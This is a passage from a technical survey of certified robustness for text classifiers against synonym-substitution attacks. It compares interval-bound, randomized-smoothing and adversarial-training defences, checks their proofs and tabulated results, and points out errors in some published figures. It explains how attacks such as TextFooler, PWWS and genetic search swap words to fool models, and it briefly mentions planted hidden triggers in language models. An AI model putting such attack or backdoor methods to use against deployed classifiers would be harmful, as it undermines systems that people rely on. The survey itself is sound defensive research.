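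The paper's introduction reports a 64% improvement in certified accuracy over earlier methods. This is the difference between Text-CRS's average over five attacks, 81.7%, and SAFER's average when the four attacks it doesn't certify are counted as zero. Under TextFooler, the only one of the five that SAFER certifies, Text-CRS averages 88.0% and SAFER 86.5%. Zhang, Hong and colleagues also state that Text-CRS beats SAFER and CISS in every substitution setting, but their table contains two exceptions. The larger is on IMDB with BERT at the highest noise level, where CISS certifies 84.0% and Text-CRS 78.8%.

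## What each guarantee covers

Two models with the same certified accuracy can offer very different protection. This table compares the main certificates and gives the confidence level where the experiments used a common one.

| Method | Model covered | Proof | Edits covered | Synonym list needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | base | absolute | any number of listed synonyms | yes |
| Interval bounds with a simplex | base | absolute | a few listed word or character changes | yes |
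| LipsLev | base | absolute | one or two character edits | no |
| SAFER; UniT, word version | smoothed | 99% confidence | any number of listed synonyms | yes |
| CISS | smoothed | 99.9% confidence | any number of listed synonyms | yes |
| UniT, noise version | smoothed | 99.9% confidence | listed synonyms that leave the number of tokens unchanged | yes |
| RanMASK, strict condition | smoothed | probabilistic | any replacement for a few words | no |
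| CERT-ED | smoothed | probabilistic | a few replaced, inserted or deleted words | no |

The table leaves out WordDP, Text-RS, Text-CRS and CluCERT because of the gaps in their proofs, and the growth bound methods because their limits don't cover the whole classifier. The original papers are easy to misread on what the second column reports. For example, Ye, Gong and Liu state SAFER's main proposition for the base model, but their proof is for the smoothed model.

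All the experiments certify unattacked test texts. In use, a classifier receives a text that someone may already have altered, and a certificate for that text covers the original only if the synonym lists are symmetric, meaning that if one word lists another, the second also lists the first. SAFER's lists are symmetric because "great" is exactly as similar to "good" as "good" is to "great". Jia and colleagues' lists are not, because they contain each word's eight nearest neighbours. A rare word may have a common word among its eight nearest neighbours while the common word has eight closer ones.

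Jia and colleagues also had to restrict the attack before they could certify against it. The genetic attack they started from looks up new neighbours after every change, so it can replace the same word repeatedly and drift from its original meaning. They allow only one replacement per word, chosen from the original word's neighbours.

### Vectors that match no word

Interval methods certify a continuous region, but almost none of the points in it correspond to text. A box in 300 dimensions has about 10⁹⁰ corners, but Jia and colleagues allow at most nine words at each position.

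A model can therefore be safe on every real text and still fail certification. Suppose a word has one synonym, their embeddings are the numbers 0 and 1, and the model predicts "positive" when the score 1 − 5x(1 − x) is above zero. Both words score 1, so swapping them doesn't change the prediction. But the score at x = 0.5 is −0.25, and any interval that contains both words also contains this point, so even exact bounds on the score would not certify the model. A convex hull, which is tighter than a box in higher dimensions, has the same problem.

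SAFER runs the base model only on real words, but the only information about the model that its proof uses is the vote shares. Suppose a review contains "masterpiece", which has no listed synonyms, and 70 other words with overlaps of 99%. A base model whose label depends only on whether "masterpiece" appears gives every version of the review the same label. SAFER still can't certify that label, because even a unanimous vote is not enough when more than 68 words have such overlaps. Interval bounds would certify it easily, because the 70 words have no effect on the model's score.

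Gaussian smoothing has both weaknesses, because it covers a whole ball of vectors and its proof relies only on the votes.

### What 99% confidence means

A 99% certificate means that, for a text that doesn't meet the condition, the sampling procedure issues a certificate by mistake at most 1% of the time. This error comes from the defender's random samples, so the 1% is not the share of attacks that succeed.

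Among 1,000 texts, one could expect up to about ten false certificates at 99% confidence and up to about one at 99.9%. The counts would be that high only if no text met the true condition. SAFER certified about 873 of every 1,000 IMDB reviews with BERT, so no more than about 128 can have failed the true condition, and one could expect at most about 1.3 false certificates at 99% confidence. A false certificate doesn't imply that an attack exists, because the condition is pessimistic.

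The confidence level applies to each text separately. To be 99% sure that 1,000 certificates are all valid, a defender could reduce the allowed error per text from 0.01 to 0.00001. With SAFER's 5,000 samples and two classes, this raises the allowance for sampling error only from 0.046 to 0.070. Repeated attempts are more dangerous. If a defender reruns the procedure 100 times with new samples and accepts any success, a text that should fail has up to a 63% chance of getting a certificate.

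### Whether the listed words keep the meaning

Ye, Yin and colleagues print in full an IMDB review in which the attack changes 23 of about 150 words. "Last night" becomes "last nuit", "before you judge" becomes "avant you judges", "women" becomes "daughter" and "toy with" becomes "plaything with". Only a few replacements, such as "loath" for "reluctant" and "males" for "men", fit their sentences.

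The result reads unnaturally, but the reviewer's opinion is still clear because the last sentence is "This films was great". (The paper labels the review negative, presumably by mistake.) A clear opinion may be enough for classification. *Brittlebench* (2026), a framework for testing how sensitive language models are to prompt changes, counts an edit as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same. Its validation checks typing errors and merged words especially carefully because they can break even this rule.

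In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined where poor substitutes come from. PWWS takes substitutes from WordNet without checking which sense of a word the text uses. In "I highly recommend it", WordNet's synonym for the right sense is "commend", but the attack may also choose "urge". Of 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in AG News texts, about 20% got a synonym in the right sense and 75% got one in the wrong sense.

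The certified methods mostly use a word's neighbours as substitutes, taken from a vector space built to keep antonyms apart. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in such a space, Chiang and Lee found on average 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 in the wrong sense and 1.55 inflected or derived forms. The other 27 were in none of WordNet's relevant lists. These figures somewhat overstate how many neighbours are poor substitutes, because WordNet is incomplete and nobody rated those 27 words by hand. Jia and colleagues and SAFER also use shorter lists.

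A stricter similarity threshold removes antonyms and unrelated words well, but it barely separates the right sense of a word from the wrong one. It also favours inflected forms, which are often closer to the original word than its true synonyms are. This fits the printed review, which contains "letting", "films" and "judges".

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning. They asked crowd workers whether individual word replacements preserved the meaning of a text fragment. For TextFooler, the best of four attacks, only 24% of replacements scored above "somewhat agree". Most attacks replace several words, and if each replacement has a 24% chance of being acceptable, the chance that three are all acceptable is 1.4%. This calculation treats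 replacements as independent, which is a rough approximation, and preserving meaning is a stricter standard than keeping the same label.

Altered texts are much more likely to keep their meaning when the replacement words are filtered well. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human raters found that 7% of the altered texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. That attack used a masked language model, which proposes words that fit a gap whether or not they mean the same as the original. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025), a language model checked each replacement, and people judged that 88% to 98% of the sampled questions kept their meaning. The synonym lists behind the certificates in the table had no such check, although Jia and colleagues do filter out improbable words and cite earlier human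 tests in which texts altered with similar substitutions kept their labels.

### Lists that are too wide or too narrow

Useless replacements such as "nuit" don't invalidate a certificate. A proof for a long list also covers every shorter list inside it, so a review certified against all 23 replacements on a list is also certified against the few sensible ones. However, some texts fail certification only because of words that no attacker would plausibly use, so certified accuracy understates how well the model withstands real synonyms.

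Entries that change the correct label are worse. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, found that TextFooler replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a film review. If a list allows this swap, a certificate for the original review proves that the model will misclassify the altered one. With such a list, a perfect classifier could not reach 100% certified accuracy. Chiang and Lee found no WordNet antonyms among the vector-space neighbours they checked, so opposites are probably rare in these lists. However, WordNet may not record pairs like "compelling" and "unconvincing" as antonyms.

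If the attacker goes outside the list, the certificate doesn't apply. Published figures for interval training appear to show this happening. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* reports lower accuracy under PWWS than Jia and colleagues certified for the same four kinds of model:

| Model | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 74.2 | 69.5 |
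| IMDB, LSTM | 63.0 | 59.6 |
| SNLI, word-vector sum | 72.7 | 72.1 |
| SNLI, attention-based | 72.4 | 67.9 |

No attack limited to the certified substitutions could do this to the same models on the same texts. The models or test samples may have differed slightly, but PWWS normally takes its synonyms from WordNet, and the second team may not have applied the filter for improbable words.

Ye, Gong and Liu leave attacks from outside the synonym list to future work, but suggest a simple fix of adding an "unknown word" token to every synonym set. This would hardly work with SAFER's proof, because the token's perturbation set would have to overlap strongly with that of every word in the vocabulary. All words would then need nearly the same set, and the smoothed model could no longer distinguish them. An attacker who may turn every word into an unknown token can also erase the whole text, so the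 methods in the table that need no list limit the number of edits instead.

### Adversarial training without a certificate

Some methods train on harmful perturbations without trying to prove anything. ASCC-defense, the method of *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, represents an attacked word as a mixture of its synonyms' embeddings,

Σⱼ wⱼ·φ(sⱼ), with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1,

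where s₁, s₂, … are the words in the synonym set. These mixtures fill the convex hull. At each training step, a gradient search looks for the weights that most change the model's prediction, and the model then trains on

−log p(y | x) + β · KL(p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x̂)),

where x̂ is the text with mixed embeddings and KL measures how far apart the two predictions are. The hull contains every real substitution, but the search may miss the worst point in it, so there is no certificate.

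An even mixture of the vectors for "good" and "fine" matches no word. A penalty of α times the average entropy of the weights, −Σⱼ wⱼ log wⱼ, therefore discourages such mixtures during the search. The entropy is 0.69 for an even mixture of two words and zero for a single word. In one experiment, raising α from 0 to 15 increased accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 78.3%, and clean accuracy also rose slightly. Training against vectors that match no word evidently wastes some of a model's capacity.

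ASCC-defense beat interval training under both attacks with every model tested. With the convolutional network on IMDB, it kept 76.2% accuracy under PWWS, but a better search could lower this figure, even below the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues certified for their own substitutions.

Ivgi and Berant illustrate how an attack can miss an error. A greedy search picks the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct label, say to 0.60, and then cannot lower it further. A different first replacement lowers it only to 0.65 but leads to two misclassified texts, with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40. Ivgi and Berant's attack keeps the rejected options and returns to them when a sequence of replacements fails.

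Ivgi and Berant use attacks of this kind in training, with real words instead of mixtures. Half of each training batch is ordinary texts, and the other half is texts altered to fool the current version of the model. This protected BERT and RoBERTa much better than the common practice of generating attacked texts once and retraining. Adding four to eight random synonym versions of each text worked about as well as that common practice and was ten times faster. Jia and colleagues had found random versions far weaker than interval training, but they used small networks and let the attacker change every word, while Ivgi and Berant limit the share of words an attack may change.

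For large language models, searching through possible prompts is expensive, so developers also perturb embeddings or hidden features. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model into an early part f and a later part g and minimise

max L(g(f(x) + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss. Embedding-space training has the same form but adds δ to the embeddings. In both cases a gradient search approximates the maximum.

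Many of the perturbed hidden states could never result from a real input. This is a drawback for a certificate, but Casper and colleagues regard it as an advantage because the training may cover failures for which developers have no example. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, a combined measure of clean performance and robustness to unfamiliar human-written attacks improved by only 1.1% over embedding-space training. In some language-model experiments, both kinds of training made a model more responsive to a hidden trigger that the researchers had planted. A certificate for word substitutions wouldn't rule out this effect either, but it would at least define which inputs are safe.

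### Matching word changes to embedding changes

Embedding-space training would be easier to interpret if we knew what size of vector change corresponds to a given word change. In *PerturbScore*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) match the two by their effect on the model's output. They replace words in a text and record how far the output moves. They then increase a radius ε in steps of 0.01 until some change to the original embeddings within that radius moves the output equally far. If no radius gives a close match, they discard the example.

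The effect of a word change is hard to judge from the text alone. In one AG News story, five TextFooler replacements changed BERT's prediction from technology, at 100% confidence, to business, at 81%. Five random replacements left the prediction at technology, with 90% confidence, even though the two edited versions scored almost the same on standard measures of sentence similarity. Li, Ren and colleagues trained a second network to predict ε from the text and its replacements, and report that it works across datasets and kinds of perturbation.

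This correspondence can't replace the maximum substitution distance R̂ in a certificate, because a certificate needs an upper limit on how far a substitution moves the embeddings. When the number of tokens stays the same, the substitution is itself an embedding change with the required effect, so the smallest change with that effect can be shorter than the substitution's actual distance but never longer. ε also describes only one substitution at a time, so it doesn't measure the effect of the worst combination.

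### Guarantees for typical edits

A different kind of guarantee asks how many of the allowed edits are harmful. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, estimate the share of a text's allowed versions that the base model classifies correctly. To get within ε of the true share with probability 1 − δ, they need more than

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random versions, or about 1,060 for an error of five percentage points at 99% confidence.

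On IMDB, attacks fooled BERT on more than 89.7% of texts by changing 4.5 words on average. Yet for over 90% of texts, the model withstood random substitutions with a probability above 0.9. Most texts therefore have some combinations of substitutions that fool the model, but these make up a small share of the possibilities, which may explain why a model that is easy to attack still copes with ordinary variation. Even so, if 5% of a text's 10³¹ possible versions fool the model, an attacker has 5 × 10²⁹ to choose from.

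Yang and colleagues measure almost the same quantity as SAFER's vote share, but they use it to describe the base model under random edits. SAFER uses the vote share to certify the smoothed model against every listed edit.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* models random variation in prompts, such as typing errors, as random changes to n numbers inside the language model, each at most c in size. If an output changes by at most γ per unit of distance, then with probability at least 1 − φ it moves by no more than

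C + cγ·√(2n·ln(2m/φ))

on any of m texts, where C limits the average shift. If distance means ordinary straight-line distance, this bound is never better than a worst-case one. The changes can't move the input by more than c√n in total, so the output can't move by more than cγ√n, which is always smaller.

The paper's second bound is more useful because it needs no limit γ, which standard attention lacks. It uses the variance V of the output's random changes instead:

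C + √(V·m/φ).

For a single text with V = 0.04, φ = 0.05 and C = 0.3, the output stays within 1.19 of its original value with 95% probability. If a correction for the average shift reduces C to 0.1, the limit falls to 0.99. A prediction whose score is 1.1 above the decision threshold will then stay the same under random typing errors with 95% probability, but an attacker can still look for the 5% of cases that the guarantee doesn't cover.

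## What certification costs in clean accuracy and computation

Guaranteeing a classifier's robustness to every listed substitution usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered text. It also takes more computing power, either in training or each time the model runs. Most methods have a setting that controls how much clean accuracy they give up for certificates, so experiments that change only that setting give the most direct evidence of the tradeoff.

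### Interval training and the weight κ

In interval training, κ sets the weight on the worst-case loss. Jia and colleagues trained convolutional networks on IMDB with κ between 0.01 and 1, and compared them with networks trained on 1 to 64 randomly altered copies of each review. They plotted clean accuracy against accuracy under the genetic attack because interval bounds can be too loose for networks trained in other ways. Adding more random copies made the networks somewhat more robust, but never highly robust. Interval training led to much higher accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy somewhat.

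At κ = 0.8, clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%, while accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 75.0%. The robust network is therefore more accurate overall only if attackers alter more than about 11% of texts. If they alter a share a of texts, the ordinary network classifies 89(1 − a) + 7.9a percent correctly and the robust one 81(1 − a) + 75a percent, and the two are equal at a ≈ 0.11.

Even with κ = 1, training still accounts for clean accuracy indirectly. The worst-case loss is never lower than the ordinary loss, so reducing the worst-case loss also limits the ordinary loss.

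Bouri and colleagues' 2026 comparison includes clean accuracy percentages for interval training and for ASCC-defense, which produces no certificate.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | ASCC-defense | Interval training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 89.7 | 84.8 | 81.7 |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 89.1 | 84.3 | 77.6 |
| Yahoo, convolutional | 72.6 | 69.0 | 63.1 |
| Yahoo, BiLSTM | 74.7 | 70.7 | 54.3 |

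ASCC-defense lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 5 points and interval training lowered it by 8 to 20. The BiLSTM lost more than the convolutional network on both datasets, probably because intervals widen with every word an LSTM reads. On IMDB, the convolutional network was slightly more accurate under attack with interval training than with ASCC-defense. On Yahoo it was less accurate with interval training (about 55% against 58% to 60%), so the certificate was the only benefit from the additional loss of clean accuracy.

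The growth bound methods have similar settings. Bouri and Saoud varied the weight β on their sensitivity penalty and found that the effect on clean and robust accuracy depended on the type of network. Bouri and colleagues also varied the weights of their two penalties, but they plot only accuracy under the PWWS attack, so the plots don't show how the weights affect clean accuracy. They report best results of 82.0% for the BiLSTM and 86.1% for the convolutional network, but their main table lists 86.1% for the BiLSTM and 80.3% for the convolutional network. They may have mixed up the two networks in one place.

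### The size of SAFER's perturbation sets

SAFER's setting, K, is the maximum number of words from which it draws a replacement. Ye, Gong and Liu tested five values of K with a convolutional network on IMDB. The last column shows certified accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 | 74.1 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 | 87.4 |
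| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 | 92.1 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 | 94.3 |
| 1000 | 67.54 | 65.13 | 96.4 |

With a larger K, synonyms share more of their possible replacements, so an attack can change fewer votes, and the certification ratio rises with each increase in K in the table. But the replacements also become less related to the original word, until the network can no longer recover the review's meaning.

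Certified accuracy is almost the same whether K is 20 or 1,000 words, but the smoothed model's clean accuracy falls from 88% to about two thirds. At K = 20, the model cannot certify a quarter of the reviews it classifies correctly, while at K = 1,000 it can certify nearly all of them.

The first increase in K, from 20 to 100 words, lowers clean accuracy by only 0.38 points, about five of the 1,250 test reviews, and certifies about 195 more reviews. At K = 100, SAFER's clean accuracy is about seven points higher than Jia and colleagues got with interval training on the same kind of network, although the two teams used different synonym lists.

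### Looser and stricter penalties for Gaussian noise

In CISS, the tradeoff between clean and certified accuracy is controlled by γ, the weight on the penalty for texts whose certified radius R is less than the maximum substitution distance R̂. Zhao and colleagues plotted certified against clean accuracy for three methods, varying γ for CISS, the amount of random replacement for SAFER, and the weight in the loss for interval training. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, and CISS came closest to that limit. SAFER's clean accuracy had to fall from 96% to 82% for a modest gain in robustness.

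Ye, Yin and colleagues changed the target distance in the penalty and kept its weight the same. R̂ combines the largest possible shifts of all the coordinates. For the looser penalty, they pretended that every coordinate shifts only as much as the one that shifts least. For the stricter penalty, they pretended that every coordinate shifts as much as the one that shifts most. With two coordinates that can shift by 0.3 and 0.4, R̂ is 0.5, the looser target is √2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.42 and the stricter one √2 × 0.4 ≈ 0.57. Over hundreds of coordinates the three targets are much further apart. These are the results on Yelp, in percent:

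| Method and penalty | Clean accuracy | Certification ratio | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISS, looser | 96.34 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| CISS, original | 93.88 | 94.38 | 88.60 |
| CISS, stricter | 89.57 | 99.56 | 89.18 |
| UniT, looser | 96.72 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| UniT, original | 93.86 | 97.21 | 91.24 |
| UniT, stricter | 90.37 | 99.15 | 89.60 |

With the looser penalty, the target is close to zero because some coordinate hardly moves under any substitution. Training therefore does little to pull synonyms together, and R̂ stays larger than R for almost every text. Switching from the looser penalty to the original lowers clean accuracy by two and a half to three points and makes nearly all correct predictions certifiable.

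A stricter penalty raises certified accuracy only if the certification ratio grows by a larger factor than clean accuracy shrinks. For CISS, the stricter penalty raised the ratio by 5.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.6%, so certified accuracy rose slightly. For UniT, where the ratio had less room to grow, it rose by 2.0% while clean accuracy fell by 3.7%, so certified accuracy dropped.

Ye, Yin and colleagues argue that loose interval bounds make the original CISS penalty too strict. If so, making it stricter should have lowered certified accuracy, but it did not. This suggests that the penalty was slightly too weak in their run, and a larger γ might have had the same effect. With the best penalty for each method, UniT's lead on Yelp shrinks from 2.6 points to 2.1.

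### Whether the loss is unavoidable

If every listed substitute preserves the correct label, accuracy and robustness don't conflict in principle, because a classifier that always gave the correct label would also give it to every altered version of a text. The losses in clean accuracy must then come from limited training data, the network or the method of proof. But if the list contains words that change the label, no classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

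With interval bounds, the proof method itself causes much of the loss in accuracy. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) started with linear networks and derived the conditions that the weights must meet for these bounds to be exact. The conditions restrict the weights so strongly that they can explain the loss of accuracy.

For example, suppose a network multiplies an input x by the weights a₁, …, aₙ and then sums the results using the weights b₁, …, bₙ. The true range of the output is proportional to |Σ aₖbₖ|, while the interval range is proportional to Σ |aₖbₖ|. The two are equal only if all the nonzero products aₖbₖ have the same sign. With ten products and random signs, this happens once in 512 cases. Training on interval bounds therefore discourages networks from subtracting one path from another, although subtraction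 often helps tell classes apart. This is consistent with Jia and colleagues' results on IMDB, where networks trained on interval bounds could not fit even their training reviews well.

According to Mao and colleagues, training on imprecise interval bounds has so far consistently worked better than training on more precise ones, although Jia and colleagues had hoped that tighter bounds would help. Mao and colleagues found that interval training, unlike methods that don't use intervals, makes a network's bounds tight. The tightness of the bounds depends mostly on the size of the regions that pass through the network in training, and less on the size of the region to be certified.

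Gaussian smoothing is instead limited by the distance between texts with different labels. Two such texts can both have a correct certificate only if their certified balls don't overlap, so their distance must be at least the sum of their two values of R̂. For example, two fifty-word reviews in which each word can move by 0.3 both have R̂ ≈ 2.12, so if their labels differ, they must be at least about 4.2 apart. If they differ only in pairs such as "great" and "terrible", with each pair 1.5 apart, they need at least eight such pairs to reach that distance. Three pairs give a distance of only about 2.6. Real reviews with opposite opinions usually differ in most of their words, which helps explain why continuous training can still certify nearly all the Yelp texts it classifies correctly.

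### Three methods on one synonym table

The methods discussed so far used different synonym lists, so their results are hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues tested three of these methods on the substitution table of Jia and colleagues, without the language-model filter for improbable words and with no limit on the number of substitutions. The figures are certified accuracy in percent.

| Method | Network | Yelp | IMDB |
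|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | convolutional | 83.81 | 68.60 |
| SAFER | BERT | 80.63 | 69.20 |
| CISS | BERT with a convolutional encoder | 90.58 | 76.45 |

CISS leads by about seven points on both datasets. Zhao and colleagues appear to have tuned it on the test set, since the figures in their tuning experiments match the test results. That can inflate a result, but probably by much less than seven points.

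SAFER does poorly on this table mostly because it loses clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82%, apparently on Yelp, where it certified 80.63%, so about 98% of its correct predictions had a certificate. The table of Jia and colleagues contains long chains of synonyms, so SAFER's random replacements can change a text's meaning. A small convolutional network with interval training beat SAFER's BERT on Yelp by three points, although BERT is a much stronger model on ordinary text.

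SAFER's accuracy under the ASCC attack was 80.63% and 69.20%, identical to its certified accuracy. This would make sense if nearly all synonyms shared a perturbation set, because substitutions would then have no effect on the vote. Alternatively, Zhao and colleagues may have reused the certified figures instead of running the attack.

### Why published rankings conflict

Other papers give very different results for the same three methods. These are certified accuracies on IMDB, with interval training on a convolutional network and the other two on BERT:

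| Source and conditions | Interval training | SAFER | CISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: Jia's table without filter, 99.9% confidence | 68.60 | 69.20 | 76.45 |
| Jia and colleagues: own table with filter, 1,000 reviews | 74.2 | – | – |
| Ye, Gong and Liu: SAFER's lists, 1,250 reviews, 99% confidence | 79.74 | 87.35 | – |
| Ye, Yin and colleagues: SAFER's procedure, 99% confidence | – | 85.36 | – |
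| Zhang, Hong and colleagues: SAFER's lists, 500 reviews, 99.9% confidence | – | 75.8 to 86.4 | 82.4 to 84.8 |

On the common table, CISS is seven points better than SAFER, whereas comparing SAFER's 87.35% with CISS's 76.45% would put SAFER 11 points ahead. The same reversal can happen within one paper. Ye, Yin and colleagues report 97.19% on Yelp for SAFER and 88.60% for CISS, each with its own test procedure. Their SAFER figure is almost 17 points higher than Zhao and colleagues' result with the same kind of model on the same dataset.

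The synonym table probably accounts for most of these differences, and it doesn't affect all methods equally. SAFER does well when synonym chains are short and badly when they link much of the vocabulary. CISS, which doesn't use chains, depends on how far the listed words can move its hidden features. The first two results for interval training suggest that filtering out improbable substitutes at test time also matters, though they came from different trained networks.

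The choice of test texts adds random error to the measured accuracy. The 95% margin of error is about 1.9 points for SAFER's 1,250 reviews, 3.1 for a sample of 500 and 0.5 for the full test set of 25,000. Zhang, Hong and colleagues, whose Text-CRS paper includes the last comparison in the table, found SAFER ahead of CISS in eight of nine settings across three datasets. In one of the eight, on IMDB, SAFER led by 82.8% to 82.4%, a difference of two reviews.

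That comparison may rank the models by how well they classify noisy text, without requiring the proof to cover all listed synonyms. This would be the case if Zhang, Hong and colleagues scored SAFER and CISS as they scored Text-CRS, with percentages that ignore the size of the certified radius. When they ran SAFER with sets of 50, 100 and 250 words, its certified accuracy with BERT on IMDB fell from 86.4% to 82.8% and then 75.8%. In SAFER's own experiment, however, certified accuracy rose between 50 and 100 words, and only clean accuracy fell steadily from there on.

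The number of samples and the confidence level usually matter less. With 5,000 samples, raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% increases SAFER's allowance for sampling error only from 0.046 to 0.055. With 300 samples, the allowance at 99% is 0.188. A text with q_X = 0.45 needs a lead of 0.90 plus the allowance. At 99% confidence, that is 0.946 with 5,000 samples, which is achievable, but 1.088 with 300, which is impossible because the lead can't exceed 1.

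Small effects can still change a close ranking. CISS lost 1.2 points on IMDB with fewer samples and lower confidence. The same loss would take SAFER from 69.20% to 68.0%, below interval training, which reaches 68.60% without sampling.

The newest papers don't settle the question because they mostly compare methods of the same kind. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues did this for AdaptDel, and Wang, Jin and colleagues did it for CluCERT. The 2026 table by Bouri and colleagues includes interval training, but its only measure of robustness is accuracy under attack.

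### Accuracies that need checking

A model's certified accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy on the same texts, yet Ye, Yin and colleagues report 89.04% certified and 87.87% clean accuracy for UniT on IMDB. They report such pairs for five of the seven versions of the loss they tested on IMDB. On AG News, they give discrete UniT 94.31% certified accuracy in one table and 92.9% clean accuracy in another. These figures therefore can't show how much discrete training lowers clean accuracy.

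Dividing certified accuracy by the certification ratio avoids this problem. On AG News, it gives a clean accuracy of about 87.3% for CISS (82.47/0.9448) and 85.4% for continuous UniT (84.32/0.9871). Zhang, Hong and colleagues measured 93.68% for BERT with ordinary training, so continuous training seems to lower clean accuracy by six to eight points on this dataset, more than on Yelp.

Out of 1,000 AG News texts, CISS would misclassify about 127 and leave 48 correct predictions uncertified. UniT would misclassify about 146 and leave only 11 correct predictions uncertified. CISS is the better choice here for a user who mostly wants correct labels.

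When a method certifies that a prediction withstands a given number of edits, called the radius, its certified accuracy depends on the radius chosen. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues warn that reporting a single number loses critical information, and they plot a curve over all radii. For CluCERT, Wang, Jin and colleagues define certified accuracy as the share of texts whose certified radius is at least δ, without requiring the prediction to be correct. Unless they set the radius of misclassified texts to zero, wrong predictions that stay the same under edits would raise CluCERT's certified accuracy.

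### Time for training and certification

Interval training is slow, but certifying the trained model is fast. Jia and colleagues found that one pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training. Interval training may also need more passes. Ye, Gong and Liu trained the interval models on IMDB for 60 passes, compared with 10 for SAFER. After training, Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 reviews with the convolutional network in five seconds. The genetic attack, which provides no certificates, took over three hours on the same reviews.

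Smoothing shifts the computation to certification. SAFER runs the model 5,000 times per text, UniT's noise version more than 9,000 times and CISS 30,050 times. With CISS, certifying all 25,000 IMDB test reviews would take about 750 million runs.

Zhao and colleagues report that this took around 12 hours on a Tesla V100 graphics processor, or about 17,400 runs per second. That seems too fast, because a V100 peaks at about 125 trillion operations per second, enough for fewer than 4,000 runs of BERT on 200-token texts. Either the version of BERT in CISS processes much shorter inputs or the team certified only part of the test set. Using 300 votes per text would reduce the work by a factor of about 86.

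The two versions of UniT also differ in training time. Ye, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on replaced words for three passes, usually in 10 minutes on an Nvidia A6000. Training with Gaussian noise took about 48 hours on an Nvidia A100, with 110 passes through Yelp and 200 through AG News. That is 288 times as long, though the ratio is imprecise because the processors differ. Most of the gap comes from the number of passes, which is 37 times as high on Yelp and 67 times as high on AG News. Ordinary fine-tuning already prepares BERT fairly well for texts with some odd words, but noise in every coordinate of its embeddings is unlike anything in its earlier training. UniT's extra loss term also roughly doubles the computation per text compared with plain cross-entropy, because the network processes both the original and the perturbed version.

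A smoothed model needs far fewer runs to predict a label than to certify it. Under the statistical test that CISS and UniT use for predictions, 11 runs are enough for 99.9% confidence if they all give the same label. If 60% of runs give one label and the rest all give another, the test typically needs about 270. A network with interval training needs one run to predict the label of any text, and its certificate applies directly to that prediction.
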